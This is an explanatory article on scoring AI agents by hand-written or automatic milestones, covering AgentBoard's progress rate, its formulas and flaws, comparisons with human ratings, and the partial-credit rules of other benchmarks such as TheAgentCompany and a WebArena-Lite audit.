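# Hand-written task milestones for evaluating AI agents, and the automatic alternatives

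## What is a task milestone, and why score agents by milestones?

A task milestone is an intermediate condition that counts as progress on a task once it is met. Papers also call milestones subgoals, checkpoints or key nodes. Researchers use them to test AI agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent may browse a website, edit files, query a database or move through a simulated house. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. The most common score is the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. A milestone score also gives credit for partly completed tasks.

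A household task shows how the two scores differ. *AgentBoard* (2024), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, is a benchmark with hand-written subgoals. In their slides on it, Ma and colleagues work through the task "put a clean bowl in the fridge". The house is simulated in text. Its state at any moment includes where the bowl is, whether it is clean and what the agent is holding. The agent does not see this state directly. It receives an observation, a short text about what is visible from where it stands, and replies with an action such as "pickup bowl 1". The action may change the state, and the agent then receives a new observation. This repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. The full record of states, observations and actions in one attempt is called a run, or in many papers a trajectory or rollout.

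The bowl task has four milestones, each worth 0.25: find the bowl, pick it up, clean it, and put it in the fridge. An agent scores 0.25 when it walks to the right countertop and finds the bowl, and 0.5 when it picks the bowl up. Walking to the sink adds nothing because it isn't a milestone. Washing the bowl raises the score to 0.75, and putting it in the fridge raises it to 1. The success score, by contrast, stays at 0 for the first four actions and rises to 1 at the fifth.

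Suppose two agents fail. One finds the bowl on the countertop and then wanders around the kitchen until its steps run out. The other washes the bowl and stops with it in hand, one action short of the end. The success rate is 0 for both, but the milestone score is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The milestone score doesn't measure effort, so an agent at 0.75 may still find the last milestone harder than the first three together.

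### Reasons for partial credit

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, argues that evaluation results should reflect partial success. For example, a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

The gap between the scores matters most when tasks are so hard that nearly every run fails. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten hacking challenges, in which the agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. In preliminary tests no agent obtained the final flag of any challenge, so every success rate would have been zero. The study therefore also gave credit for checkpoints such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine, and the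 best model reached 35% of the checkpoints on average.

Developers also use milestones to find out where an agent gets stuck. In *AgentQuest*, Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) ran a GPT-4 agent on Mastermind, the game of guessing a secret four-digit code from feedback on each guess. They tracked the agent's progress and its repetition rate, a measure of how often it repeats earlier actions. For about 22 steps the agent tried new codes and got a little over half of the digits right. Then progress stalled and repetitions climbed, because the agent kept submitting codes it had already tried. They then added a simple memory, so that the program asked for a new guess whenever the agent proposed an old one. Success rose from 47% to 60%. That is a difference of only two games out of 15, but a rerun with 60 games gave a similar gain, from 43% to 62%. The success rate alone would not have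 shown why the agent lost more than half of its games.

### A general definition

Gioacchini and colleagues also give a definition broad enough to cover most later work. Let *S* be the set of all possible environment states. The evaluator chooses a set of milestones *M*, a subset of *S*, that the agent needs to reach on the way to the solution, and a scoring function *f* over those milestones. The progress rate at step *t*, computed with *f*, measures how far the agent has come on a scale from 0 to 1.

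The more milestones *M* contains, the finer the score. If the only milestone is the solved state, the progress rate is 0 or 1 for each task, and its average over tasks is the success rate. The success rate is therefore the coarsest version of the progress rate. With four equally weighted milestones, as in the bowl task, a run can score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If *M* contains nearly all of *S*, almost every change in the environment affects the score.

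In Mastermind, if the secret code is 5618, the milestones are its four digits, and *f* counts how many are in the right place. The guess 2318 has two, the 1 and the 8, so the progress rate is 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent then guesses 1234, no digit is in the right place and the rate falls to 0. The definition allows the rate to fall, while other benchmarks keep the highest value a run has reached.

Some milestones do not strictly fit the definition because they are not states of an environment. The digits of a code are one example. Another is AgentQuest's milestones for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, which are a sequence of actions. The agent succeeded in 86% of ALFWorld games but had an average progress rate of only 74%. The average would have been at least 86% if every solved game had counted as full progress, so some successful runs presumably reached the goal without completing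 every milestone.

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) includes milestones that are not environment states. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. One milestone requires the settings database to show the service as on. Another requires the agent to call the contact-search tool with the correct arguments. A search changes nothing in the database, so a definition based only on the environment's state would exclude the second milestone. It is safer to define a milestone as a condition on the run, which may concern a state, an action or an observation.

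This also separates milestones from end-state grading, which judges a run only by the condition in which it leaves the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may close with the message that it has booked the flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. (The same guide advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took.)

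End-state grading need not be all-or-nothing, and partial credit of this sort is older than agents built on large language models. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark for simulated household robots, has the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", with four goal conditions:

- a potato is sliced;
- a slice is hot;
- a slice lies on a counter;
- the slice on the counter is the hot one.

An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four conditions and scores 50%. All the conditions are checked at the end of the run. A milestone score would also credit the agent for heating a slice that later went cold.

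The results in *ALFRED* are a reason to interpret small partial scores with some care. In rooms of a kind seen in training, the best model completed 4.0% of the test tasks and met 9.4% of the goal conditions. A version that received no instructions completed only 0.2% of the tasks, but it still met 5.0% of the conditions, more than half the best model's share, by handling objects familiar from its training.

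### Four choices behind the word

Two benchmarks that both report milestone scores may differ in who writes the milestones, when they write them, how the evaluator detects that a run has reached one, and how the separate results are combined into a score.

Milestones can be hand-written, generated or discovered. A person sets hand-written milestones for a particular task before the agent runs. Lu and colleagues had one expert write their 1,032 test scenarios and another play the part of the agent to check the milestones. Generated milestones are written by a language model from the task description before the run. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several plans from the instruction, the list of available tools and information about the starting state. It discards drafts that fail automatic checks and keeps the milestones that most of the remaining drafts share.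 Discovered milestones come from analysis of recorded runs. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent attempt the same task several times, then looks for intermediate states that are associated with success, without any human labels.

Hand-written and generated milestones exist before the run, so every agent is scored against the same list. Discovered milestones need at least one run to start from. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single run. After an agent has finished a job on a phone or computer, a language model reads the record and picks out the steps on which success depended. Two runs of the same task can therefore end up with different milestones, in which case "three out of four" for one run and "three out of five" for the other are not on the same scale.

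The simplest way to detect a milestone is to search for a text pattern. For a task with a pencil, Ma and colleagues search the observations for "You pick up the pencil" followed by any number. A state check instead inspects the environment, for example the entry for cellular service in a settings database. If neither works, a judge model, which is a language model that reads the run, decides whether the agent reached the milestone. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), each subgoal is a grading note in plain language for such a judge, which reduces the need to program special checks for every dataset. According to Anthropic, checks in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid run departs from the expected pattern; judge models are flexible, but they cost more, can vary from one reading to the next and need calibration against human graders. Instead of a yes or no, Lu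 and colleagues score each turn of a run from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the milestone.

An agent's score is usually the share of milestones it reaches. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, uses this rule but also counts a check as failed if its prerequisite fails. If the bowl task made washing the bowl a prerequisite for putting it in the fridge, an agent that put a dirty bowl in the fridge would score 2/4 instead of 3/4.

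*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) shows how much the rule alone can matter. Its tasks consist of checkpoints, and each checkpoint consists of smaller evaluation steps. Take a task with two checkpoints, one with two steps and one with eight, and an agent that gets both steps of the small checkpoint right and four of the eight in the large one. Its success is 0, since some steps are wrong. The benchmark has three partial scores besides:

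- If only complete checkpoints count, the agent has one of two, or 0.5.
- If each checkpoint earns credit for the part done, the average of 1 and 0.5 is 0.75.
- If all steps go into one pool, six of ten are right, which makes 0.6.

The run is the same in all three cases. Readers who compare "progress" across two benchmarks without checking how each one calculates it may mistake a difference in scoring rules for a difference in agent performance.

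A benchmark can be manual in some of these choices and automatic in others. Al-Kaswan and colleagues fixed their checkpoints by hand in advance, using public write-ups of the challenges, but used language models to summarise the logs and judge which checkpoints the agent had reached. Detection can also be mixed within one task. In the household tasks of Ma and colleagues, people wrote text patterns to detect every milestone except the last, which uses the simulator's own signal that the task is complete.

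| Work | Who or what supplies the milestones | When | How detection works | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, household tasks | people | before the run | text patterns and the simulator's success signal | share reached |
| Lu and colleagues | people | before the run | similarity to a required state or action | average similarity |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | people, from public write-ups | before the run | judge model | number reached |
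| Shi and colleagues | language model | before the run | checks on tool calls and state changes | quality scores for each stage of the run |
| Li and colleagues | language model | after the run | judge model | one yes-or-no verdict |
| Qian and colleagues | statistics over successful and failed runs | after a group of runs | match with a recorded state | credit for single actions |

The last two rows differ from the rest in purpose. Qian and colleagues use their milestones to train an agent, by rewarding actions that lead towards states associated with success. Li and colleagues also built their method mainly to supply rewards for training. To decide whether a run succeeded, they have another model assess the whole chain of evidence instead of counting milestones.

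## How does AgentBoard turn hand-written subgoals into a score?

AgentBoard reports a progress rate from 0 to 1 alongside the success rate for every task. Ma and colleagues present it as the first benchmark to measure language-model agents' intermediate progress in such detail. Its tasks range from household chores to online shopping, and no single measure of progress suits them all. For somewhat more than half of the problems, a program measures how closely the environment matches the goal state. For the rest, the program counts how many hand-written subgoals the agent has reached.

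### The tasks

The paper counts nine types of task and 1,013 environments. An environment here is one concrete problem, with a starting situation and a goal.

| Task | What the agent does | Environments | How the program measures progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | household chores in a text simulation | 134 | subgoals |
| ScienceWorld | school science experiments, such as finding a melting point | 90 | subgoals |
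| BabyAI | finds and moves objects in a grid of rooms | 112 | subgoals |
| Jericho | text adventure games | 20 | subgoals |
| PDDL | planning puzzles: stacking blocks, mixing cocktails, moving balls, changing tyres | 60 | similarity |
| WebShop | buys a product that fits a description | 251 | similarity |
| WebArena | works on shopping, forum, software and content-management sites | 245 | similarity |
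| Tool-Query | looks up facts on weather, films and research papers | 60 | subgoals |
| Tool-Operation | edits a to-do list or a spreadsheet | 40 | subgoals for the list, similarity for the spreadsheet |

These numbers come from the description Ma and colleagues published with the data. They add up to 1,012, one fewer than the total in the paper.

A model's overall score is the plain average of its nine task scores. The two web tasks contain almost half of the environments but make up only two ninths of the score, and one Jericho game counts for as much as twelve or thirteen WebShop purchases. GPT-4, the best model in the 2024 tests, had an average success rate of 47.9%, which falls to 40.7% if every environment counts equally. A Stanford lab's item-by-item record of AgentBoard results also gives GPT-4 a success rate of 40.7%.

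### Similarity to the goal state

In some tasks a program can compare the present state directly with the desired one. Let *g* be the goal state, *s*ᵢ the state after step *i*, and *f* a function that returns their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The progress rate at step *t* is the highest similarity so far:

*r*ₜ = max over all *i* ≤ *t* of *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*)

The planning puzzles are the simplest case. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes a state as a list of facts such as "Block a is on the table". If *G* is the set of facts that the goal requires and *P* the set of facts that currently hold, the similarity is the share of required facts that hold:

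*f* = |*G* ∩ *P*| / |*G*|

Suppose the goal is that block a is on block b and block b is on the table, and both blocks are now on the table. One of the two required facts holds, so the progress rate is 0.5. Once the agent puts a on b, the rate rises to 1.

If both blocks were on the table at the start, the agent would score 0.5 before doing anything. Ma and colleagues write that the progress rate starts at 0, but the formula includes the starting state and would give 0.5. In practice this unearned credit can't have been large, because the weakest result on the puzzles was Llama2-13b's average of 4.1%, and an agent can't score below its starting position if the formula keeps the maximum. Either few puzzles begin with required facts in place, or the program discounts them.

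Keeping the maximum matters when an agent has to undo a step. Suppose the goal is a on b and b on c, all three blocks start on the table, and the agent begins by stacking a on b. The similarity is 0.5. But the agent can't move b with another block on top of it, so it must take a off again, and the similarity drops to 0. It returns to 0.5 when b is on c and reaches 1 when a is back on b. The progress rate over these steps is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The score would have dipped under the method Gioacchini and colleagues use for Mastermind. With AgentBoard's rule, an agent loses no credit for a necessary detour, but an agent that reaches 0.5 and then scatters the blocks for good also keeps its 0.5.

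For spreadsheet tasks, people prepare a correct copy of the finished sheet. The similarity is the share of cells that have the same value as the cell in the same position in the correct copy. In one GPT-4 run, the agent had to fill in a column of profits and then sort the table. Calculating the profit in one row moved its progress rate from 0.47 to 0.49. The measure can register very small steps, but because it compares cells by position, one extra row near the top of a sheet shifts everything below it and makes correct values count as wrong.

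#### Shopping

WebShop needs a more elaborate comparison because the agent passes through several pages before it buys anything. Ma and colleagues took over the benchmark's existing formula for comparing a product with a request:

*f* = *f*_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The factor *f*_type lowers a product's score if it is obviously the wrong type, such as a shirt when the customer asked for trousers. The program applies the formula on three pages. On the search results page, it scores the best product listed. On the product's page, it scores the best version the agent could still select. On the order page, it scores what the agent chose. The progress rate is the average of these three scores.

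One request in the benchmark is for water-resistant brown pants for less than 40 dollars. Treat "water resistant" as an attribute and "brown" as an option, so that with the price there are three points to earn. Now imagine the following run:

- The search returns a perfect pair, so the results page scores 1.
- The agent opens a different pair, which is water-resistant and available in brown but costs 55 dollars. The product page scores 2/3.
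- It orders them in black. Only the attribute still matches, and the order page scores 1/3.

The average is 2/3, even though the product is the wrong colour and the wrong price. The agent earned a third of the maximum score just by typing a sensible search query. This helps explain why weak models do so well on WebShop.

#### Web pages

For WebArena the program compares the address of the page that the agent has open with the address it should reach. It also checks whether the page contains certain required pieces of content. The formula in the paper is

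*r* = *n*/(*m* + *n*) × *r*_d × (*r*_q + *r*_p) + *m*/(*m* + *n*) × *r*_c

Here *n* is the number of components in an address, always 3, and *m* is the number of required pieces of content. The domain score *r*_d is 1 if the agent is on the right site and 0 otherwise. The query score *r*_q measures how much text the agent's address and the target address share in the same order. The parameter score *r*_p is an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's parameters that are correct with the share of the target's parameters that the agent has. If the target page needs two parameters and the agent's address has one of them and no others, *r*_p is about 0.67. The content score *r*_c is the share of the required content that is present.

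As printed, this formula is missing something, because it can exceed 1 and a progress rate should not. If a task has no required content (*m* = 0) and the agent reaches exactly the right address, all three address scores are 1 and the result is 3/3 × 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. If the task requires one piece of content and that is also present, the result is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 = 1.75.

One obvious repair is to divide the sum of the query and parameter scores by 2. Another is to give the domain its own share, so that the address part becomes *r*_d × (1 + *r*_q + *r*_p)/3, which would fit the statement that an address has three components. Both give 1 for a perfect match. But if no content is required, an agent that is on the right site and has nothing else right would score 0 under the first repair and a third of the full score under the second. That difference would matter, because the models' average progress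 on WebArena ranged from 7.9% to 39.4%. Anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers would need to take the rule from the released program rather than the paper.

### Hand-written subgoals

Kitchen tasks have no equally natural measure of distance. When the goal is to have a clean egg in the microwave, it is hard to tell whether an agent holding a dirty egg is a quarter or half of the way there. For such tasks, people divide the goal into *K* subgoals by hand, because the models of the time could not produce accurate ones. For each subgoal they write a regular expression, a search pattern that allows parts of the text to vary. The function *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ) is 1 if the pattern for subgoal *k* matches at step *i*, and 0 otherwise.

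Ma and colleagues divide the egg task into four subgoals: open the fridge, take an egg from it, clean the egg in the sink, and put it in the microwave. The pattern for the first subgoal is slightly broader than its description, because it matches any observation in which the agent sees an egg, even one on the countertop. In the paper's excerpt of a GPT-4 run, the agent earns its first credit at the second step, when it opens the fridge and sees an egg among other things. The table continues that run to a successful end. Its last two columns give the progress rate by the formula as printed and by the rule that the benchmark's published examples follow.

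| Step | Action | Subgoal matched at this step | Formula as printed | Credit accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the fridge | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | open the fridge | egg found | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | take the egg | egg picked up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | go to the sink | none | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | clean the egg | egg cleaned | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | go to the microwave | none | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | open the microwave | none | 0.25 | 0.75 |
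| 8 | put the egg in | task complete | 0.25 | 1 |

The printed formula is

*r*ₜ = max over all *i* ≤ *t* of [ (1/*K*) × Σₖ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ) ]

The formula first averages the subgoal matches at each step and then takes the highest average. When the agent picks up the egg, the new observation matches the second pattern but no longer the first. The average therefore stays at 0.25, and the maximum never rises above that, even when the agent completes the task. The benchmark can't work this way, because the definition also requires a completed task to score 1. The bowl task in the slides by Ma and colleagues shows the intended behaviour, with scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

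Exchanging the maximum and the sum gives those values:

*r*ₜ = (1/*K*) × Σₖ max over all *i* ≤ *t* of *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ)

AgentBoard's program counts a subgoal as met if any step so far has matched it, and the score is the share of subgoals met. The formula printed in the paper gives the same result only if "state" means everything the agent has seen since the start. Under any other reading, someone who programmed the printed formula would get a different benchmark.

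The corrected rule gives an agent the same credit for completing the subgoals in any order the environment allows, even though they are written as a sequence in which each leads to the next. As with the similarity score, the agent also keeps credit for work it later undoes.

#### What a subgoal is worth

AgentBoard gives every subgoal within a task the same weight. In ScienceWorld's original scoring, a few main subgoals were enough for the full 100 points, while others, such as getting to the room with the orange juice, might earn a single point. Ma and colleagues objected that an agent could do a good deal of necessary work and still score very little. They reworded some tasks so that only one set of subgoals would fit, then wrote new subgoals that were spread more evenly over the task.

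The new scheme is generous in the early part of a task. To freeze orange juice, an agent has to produce five observations:

- it has moved to the kitchen;
- the freezer is open;
- the fridge is open;
- the thermometer shows a temperature;
- there is solid orange juice.

Each subgoal is worth 0.2. Any whole-number temperature satisfies the fourth pattern, including the room's, so an agent that walks into the kitchen, opens both appliances and reads the thermometer scores 0.8 even though the juice is still liquid. The old scheme would have given this agent close to zero, which seems too low, but 0.8 seems high.

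Short lists have a similar effect. In the sample record from Ma and colleagues' data description, the task of finding the animal with the longest life span has two subgoals: go outside, and focus on the crocodile egg. The agent earns half of the score by going through a door, and only the other half requires knowing something about animals. In AlfWorld, the task "put two soapbars in garbagecan" has subgoals for finding a bar, picking it up and throwing it away, plus a task-completion signal. An agent that disposes of one bar scores 0.75, and all the work on the other bar adds the remaining 0.25.

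In text adventures, it can be hard to tell from the goal alone which actions should count as subgoals. In one Jericho game, the player must get out of the house and escape the city by car without getting caught. At step 29 of a GPT-4 run, the agent takes a shower and its progress rate rises from 0.43 to 0.57, which is consistent with going from three to four of seven subgoals. Presumably the player has to shower before leaving, and only someone who has played the game would know to include that as a subgoal.

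The database tasks have the most mechanical procedure for writing subgoals. Ma and colleagues designed the search functions so that none can be replaced by a combination of others. An annotator works out which calls a question requires, runs them, and turns each output into a subgoal. For a question about a paper's author, for example, the subgoals are the replies the database should give along the way. An agent gets no credit for knowing the answer without looking it up, and the questions are meant to be ones that models could not answer from memory.

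#### Reading the score along a run

The program updates the progress rate after every action but does not show it to the agent. *Using Wandb to Launch AgentBoard*, a guide from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, explains how to inspect the progress rate. For each problem, a table lists the actions, observations and progress rate at each step, with a small plot of where the rate rises.

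In the guide's example, GPT-3.5-Turbo has to look at a bowl under a desk lamp in AlfWorld. It finds both objects but then keeps searching the room instead of switching the lamp on. Finding each object and picking up the bowl are subgoals, so the score for such a run stops rising at 0.5 or 0.75. A developer can start reading the run where the score levels off. The guide suggests that the model may have lost track of its situation because of a memory problem, but the score alone can't confirm that.

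The same record, averaged over many runs, shows how long a model keeps making progress. GPT-4 and Claude 2 kept progressing across 30 steps in AlfWorld and the planning puzzles. Most open-weight models stopped after about six steps, but Llama3-70b and DeepSeek-67b were exceptions. Even the strong models levelled off early on WebArena and the tool tasks.

### Comparison with human ratings

Ma and colleagues checked the progress rate against human judgement. They collected 480 runs, 60 for each of eight tasks, from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four of the paper's authors read each run with its task description and, without seeing the automatic score, rated its progress as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The human score was the average of the four ratings. For every task, the Pearson correlation between the human and automatic scores was above 0.95. (A correlation of 1 means that the points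 lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.) The four raters also agreed substantially with one another.

This is good evidence that the automatic scoring works. If the text patterns had often missed an egg the agent picked up, or credited one it didn't, the automatic scores would have diverged from those of people who read the runs. The same evidence makes serious errors in the choice of subgoals unlikely, at least by the standards of the people who chose them.

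Those raters, however, were the authors, who had worked on the tasks and the definition of progress, so they were likely to divide a run much as the subgoal lists do. Someone who sees finding, taking, cleaning and placing the egg as four equal steps will rate a run that stops after the third at 75%, which is also the program's score. The five-point scale even has the same values as the possible scores on a task with four subgoals. An outsider might feel that an agent with an unfrozen carton of juice and an open freezer has barely begun. Ratings by people who had never seen the benchmark would have been a harder test.

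The correlation also doesn't show whether the program's scores equal the human ones, since it would still be 1 if the program gave every run exactly half the human score. It rises when the sample contains many clear failures and successes, because those are easy to agree on and the difficult cases in the middle then carry less weight. All the runs came from three models that were strong for their time. The study had none from weak models, which hardly ever finish a task and for which the progress rate is supposed to be most useful.

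Finally, the raters judged how far a run had come, not how likely the agent was to finish. We can infer little about an agent's chance of finishing from high agreement on its progress.

### Results from 2024

Ma and colleagues tested 19 models. Newer models have long since overtaken all of them, but the results still show how the two scores behave. The table gives some of these results in per cent, for all nine tasks and for WebShop alone.

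| Model | Progress, all tasks | Success, all tasks | Progress, WebShop | Success, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 47.9 | 76.5 | 39.0 |
| Claude 2 | 48.9 | 26.2 | 74.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.4 | 19.7 | 76.4 | 35.1 |
| Lemur-70b | 30.8 | 8.3 | 71.8 | 11.6 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 30.0 | 7.6 | 71.7 | 23.5 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 25.8 | 10.0 | 65.5 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7b | 24.6 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 13.9 |
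| Vicuna-13b | 23.1 | 4.3 | 73.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama2-13b | 18.9 | 2.1 | 63.5 | 10.8 |

The paper's main argument for the progress rate is that it distinguishes between models with similar success rates. For example, Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b have success rates of 3.9% and 2.1%, but their progress rates are 24.6% and 18.9%. Ma and colleagues conclude that Mistral-7b is generally the better agent.

The example is weaker than it looks. About 60% of the gap comes from two of the nine tasks, ScienceWorld and Tool-Query. In repeated runs reported in the paper's appendix, Mistral-7b's progress rate on Tool-Query was 36.0% instead of 51.0%, barely above Llama2-13b's 34.5%. The overall gap shrank to 3.5 points, with Mistral-7b at 22.6% and Llama2-13b at 19.1%, give or take 1.9 points. The success rates changed much less. Mistral-7b's fell from 3.3% to 0% on Tool-Query, and every other change was below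 one point. Averaged over the nine tasks, the success rates were 3.6% for Mistral-7b and 2.0% for Llama2-13b. (The appendix gives Llama2-13b's average as 0.6%, but that doesn't match its figures for the individual tasks.) The progress rate therefore showed a larger gap between the two models, but it was also noisier, and it is not clear that it distinguished them more reliably.

On WebShop the relation is reversed. Vicuna-13b nearly equals GPT-4 on progress, with 73.3% against 76.5%, but it completes 21.9% of purchases, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4. Fourteen of the 19 models have a progress rate between 71% and 77% on this task, and their success rates range from 11.6% to 39.0%, so the progress rate is almost no help in choosing a shopping agent from this list. This is probably because the score gives most of the credit for a reasonable search and a roughly suitable product, while the models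 differ in whether they get the last details right.

These high scores also make up much of a weak model's average progress across the nine tasks. WebShop contributes 7.1 of Llama2-13b's 18.9 points and 8.1 of Vicuna-13b's 23.1, more than a third in both cases.

The two scores sometimes rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b has a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b but a lower success rate. Ma and colleagues trace this to the tool tasks, where the larger model often did the work and then failed to issue the "finish" action. They consider this an advantage of the progress rate, because such habits affect it less. That is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model plans and uses its tools. But for someone who wants the job done, failing to stop is a real defect, which the success rate captures.

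In AlfWorld, GPT-4 had a higher progress rate than AgentLM-70b (65.5% to 58.4%), but AgentLM-70b, which had trained on runs from this environment, had a higher success rate (50.7% to 43.3%). The difference in success could easily be due to chance, because GPT-4's success rate had a margin of about 20 points in the repeated runs. These results are therefore weak evidence that training taught AgentLM-70b to complete tasks it had partly done.

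Longer tasks also affect the two scores differently. AgentBoard calls a problem hard if it has more subgoals or goal conditions than a cutoff set for its task, such as three in AlfWorld. From easy to hard problems, GPT-4's success rate fell from 65.6% to 34.4%, while its progress rate fell from 79.2% to 62.7%. On the web tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-70b made slightly more progress on hard problems but succeeded less often. GPT-3.5-Turbo's progress rate rose from 49.7% to 50.4% as its success rate fell from 25.0% to 14.4%, and Llama3-70b's progress rate rose from 53.6% to 55.0% as its success rate fell from 23.3% to 18.1%.

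## How do other benchmarks combine milestones into a score?

AgentBoard gives every milestone in a task the same weight, accepts milestones in any order and never takes credit back. Other benchmarks differ from it on each of these points. Their rules are easiest to compare on a single run, so imagine an office agent with four milestones:

- A: the month's sales file is in the agent's folder;
- B: the file is free of duplicate rows;
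- C: there is a chart of the sales;
- D: the manager has received the chart.

The agent downloads the file and removes the duplicates. Then it downloads the file again and overwrites the clean copy, which undoes B. It draws a chart from the uncleaned file and stops without sending it.

If a benchmark never withdraws credit, the agent gets credit for A, B and C and scores 3/4 = 0.75. If it counts only the milestones that hold at the end, the agent gets credit for A and C and scores 2/4 = 0.5.

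### Points and a bonus for finishing

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) set the 175 tasks of *TheAgentCompany* in a simulated software company, where the agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages simulated colleagues. They divided each task into checkpoints and gave each one points according to its importance. In a task to set up a database server, copying the code earns 1 point, building the program earns 3 and starting the server earns 2. Building earns the most because the agent must first work out what to change in a configuration file, so difficulty also affects the points. Someone who had not written the task then checked that the points were consistent.

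People chose these weights deliberately, using their judgement. In the pooled score of *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, a checkpoint's weight instead depends on how finely the benchmark's designers divided the checking.

The TheAgentCompany score for a task is

*S* = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In an example from the paper, the agent has to close one planning period of a software project and prepare the next. It moves the unfinished issues (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It copies the project's code but fails to run a script on it (1 of 2), and it never gets to the report or the manager's feedback (0 of 3). That makes 4 of 8 points and a score of 0.25.

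An agent that doesn't finish a task scores below 0.5 on it. In the database task, copying the code and building the program earns 4 of 6 points and a score of 0.33. Starting the server then raises the score to 1, so the last 2 points add two thirds of the score. The rule favours finishing some tasks over nearly finishing many. An agent that completes five out of ten tasks and earns no points on the rest averages 0.5, while one that earns 90% of the points on each of the ten averages 0.45.

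The office run's score depends on how TheAgentCompany checks B. Its checking programs run after the agent has finished. Some inspect files and websites, while others search the record of the run. A program that opened the sales file would find the duplicates and credit only A and C, for a score of 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25. A program that searched the record for the removal of the duplicates would also credit B, for a score of 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375.

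The best agent in the paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Completed tasks score 1, so they account for 30.3 of the 39.3 percentage points, and partial credit accounts for the other 9. The agent therefore earned about 26% of the available points on the tasks it failed. Another model completed 1.7% of the tasks and scored 5.7%, with 4 percentage points coming from partial credit. The combined score therefore mostly reflects completed tasks for strong agents and partial progress for weak ones.

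Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company* avoids this mixture by reporting pass or fail and the share of checkpoints met as two separate numbers. This 2026 adaptation of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also offers alternative checks for some tasks, because several of the original ones rejected correct answers over small differences in format or required results that the task instructions did not include. Xu, Song and colleagues had partly guarded against such errors by giving the agent full credit when the final product is sound, even if a checking program misjudges an intermediate step.

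### Credit that the agent can lose

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, define a score that falls when the agent undoes its work. WebArena-Lite consists of 165 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, software-development and map sites, and its own program only decides between pass and fail. For the audit, reviewers also split tasks into subgoals that they could verify. If a task has *m* subgoals, and *z*ₖ(*t*) is 1 when subgoal *k* holds after step *t* and 0 when it doesn't, progress is

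*P*(*t*) = (1/*m*) × Σₖ *z*ₖ(*t*)

In the office run, *P* rises to 0.25 and then 0.5, drops to 0.25 when the agent overwrites the file, and returns to 0.5 with the chart.

Gan and colleagues also record the highest value that *P* has reached, so that a later mistake doesn't hide that a task was once complete. For the office run this peak is 0.5, not 0.75, because A, B and C never held at the same time. AgentBoard's printed formula and its program differ in the same way. The formula uses the agent's progress at its best single moment, while the program counts everything the agent ever achieved.

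A score based on the current state works only if all the milestones can be true at the same time. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes a task in which a robot opens a drawer, picks up a medicine bottle, puts it in the drawer and closes the drawer. After a perfect run, the drawer is no longer open and the robot is no longer holding the bottle, so two of the four milestones are false and *P* is 0.5. Milestones for this score therefore have to describe lasting results, such as "the bottle is in the drawer".

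#### What the audit found

The audit's main results concern the pass-or-fail grades. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with a memory module on all 165 tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to carry out the task. WebArena-Lite's program graded the runs first. Reviewers then checked every failure and changed it to a success only if the state of the site, the screenshots, the action results or the final answer, and not just the agent's own notes, showed that the agent had met the request.

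Of the 468 runs that the program had marked as failures, 47 were actually successes, with between 9 and 14 in each setting. Counting them raised the total in the best setting, which used guidance and 25 actions, from 51 completed tasks to 63 (30.9% to 38.2%). The program commonly failed runs because the correct answer was in an unexpected format, because it missed changes to the site, or because an invalid closing action followed a correct result.

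The corrections also affected comparisons between settings. With 15 actions, the program passed 49 tasks both with and without guidance. After review the totals were 61 and 58. With 25 actions, guidance was ahead by eight tasks before review and by six after it. (Neither corrected difference was statistically significant.)

The reviewers looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise the success rate. The audit would have missed any run that the program wrongly passed. Each setting had only one run per task, and Gan and colleagues give no figure for how often two reviewers agreed.

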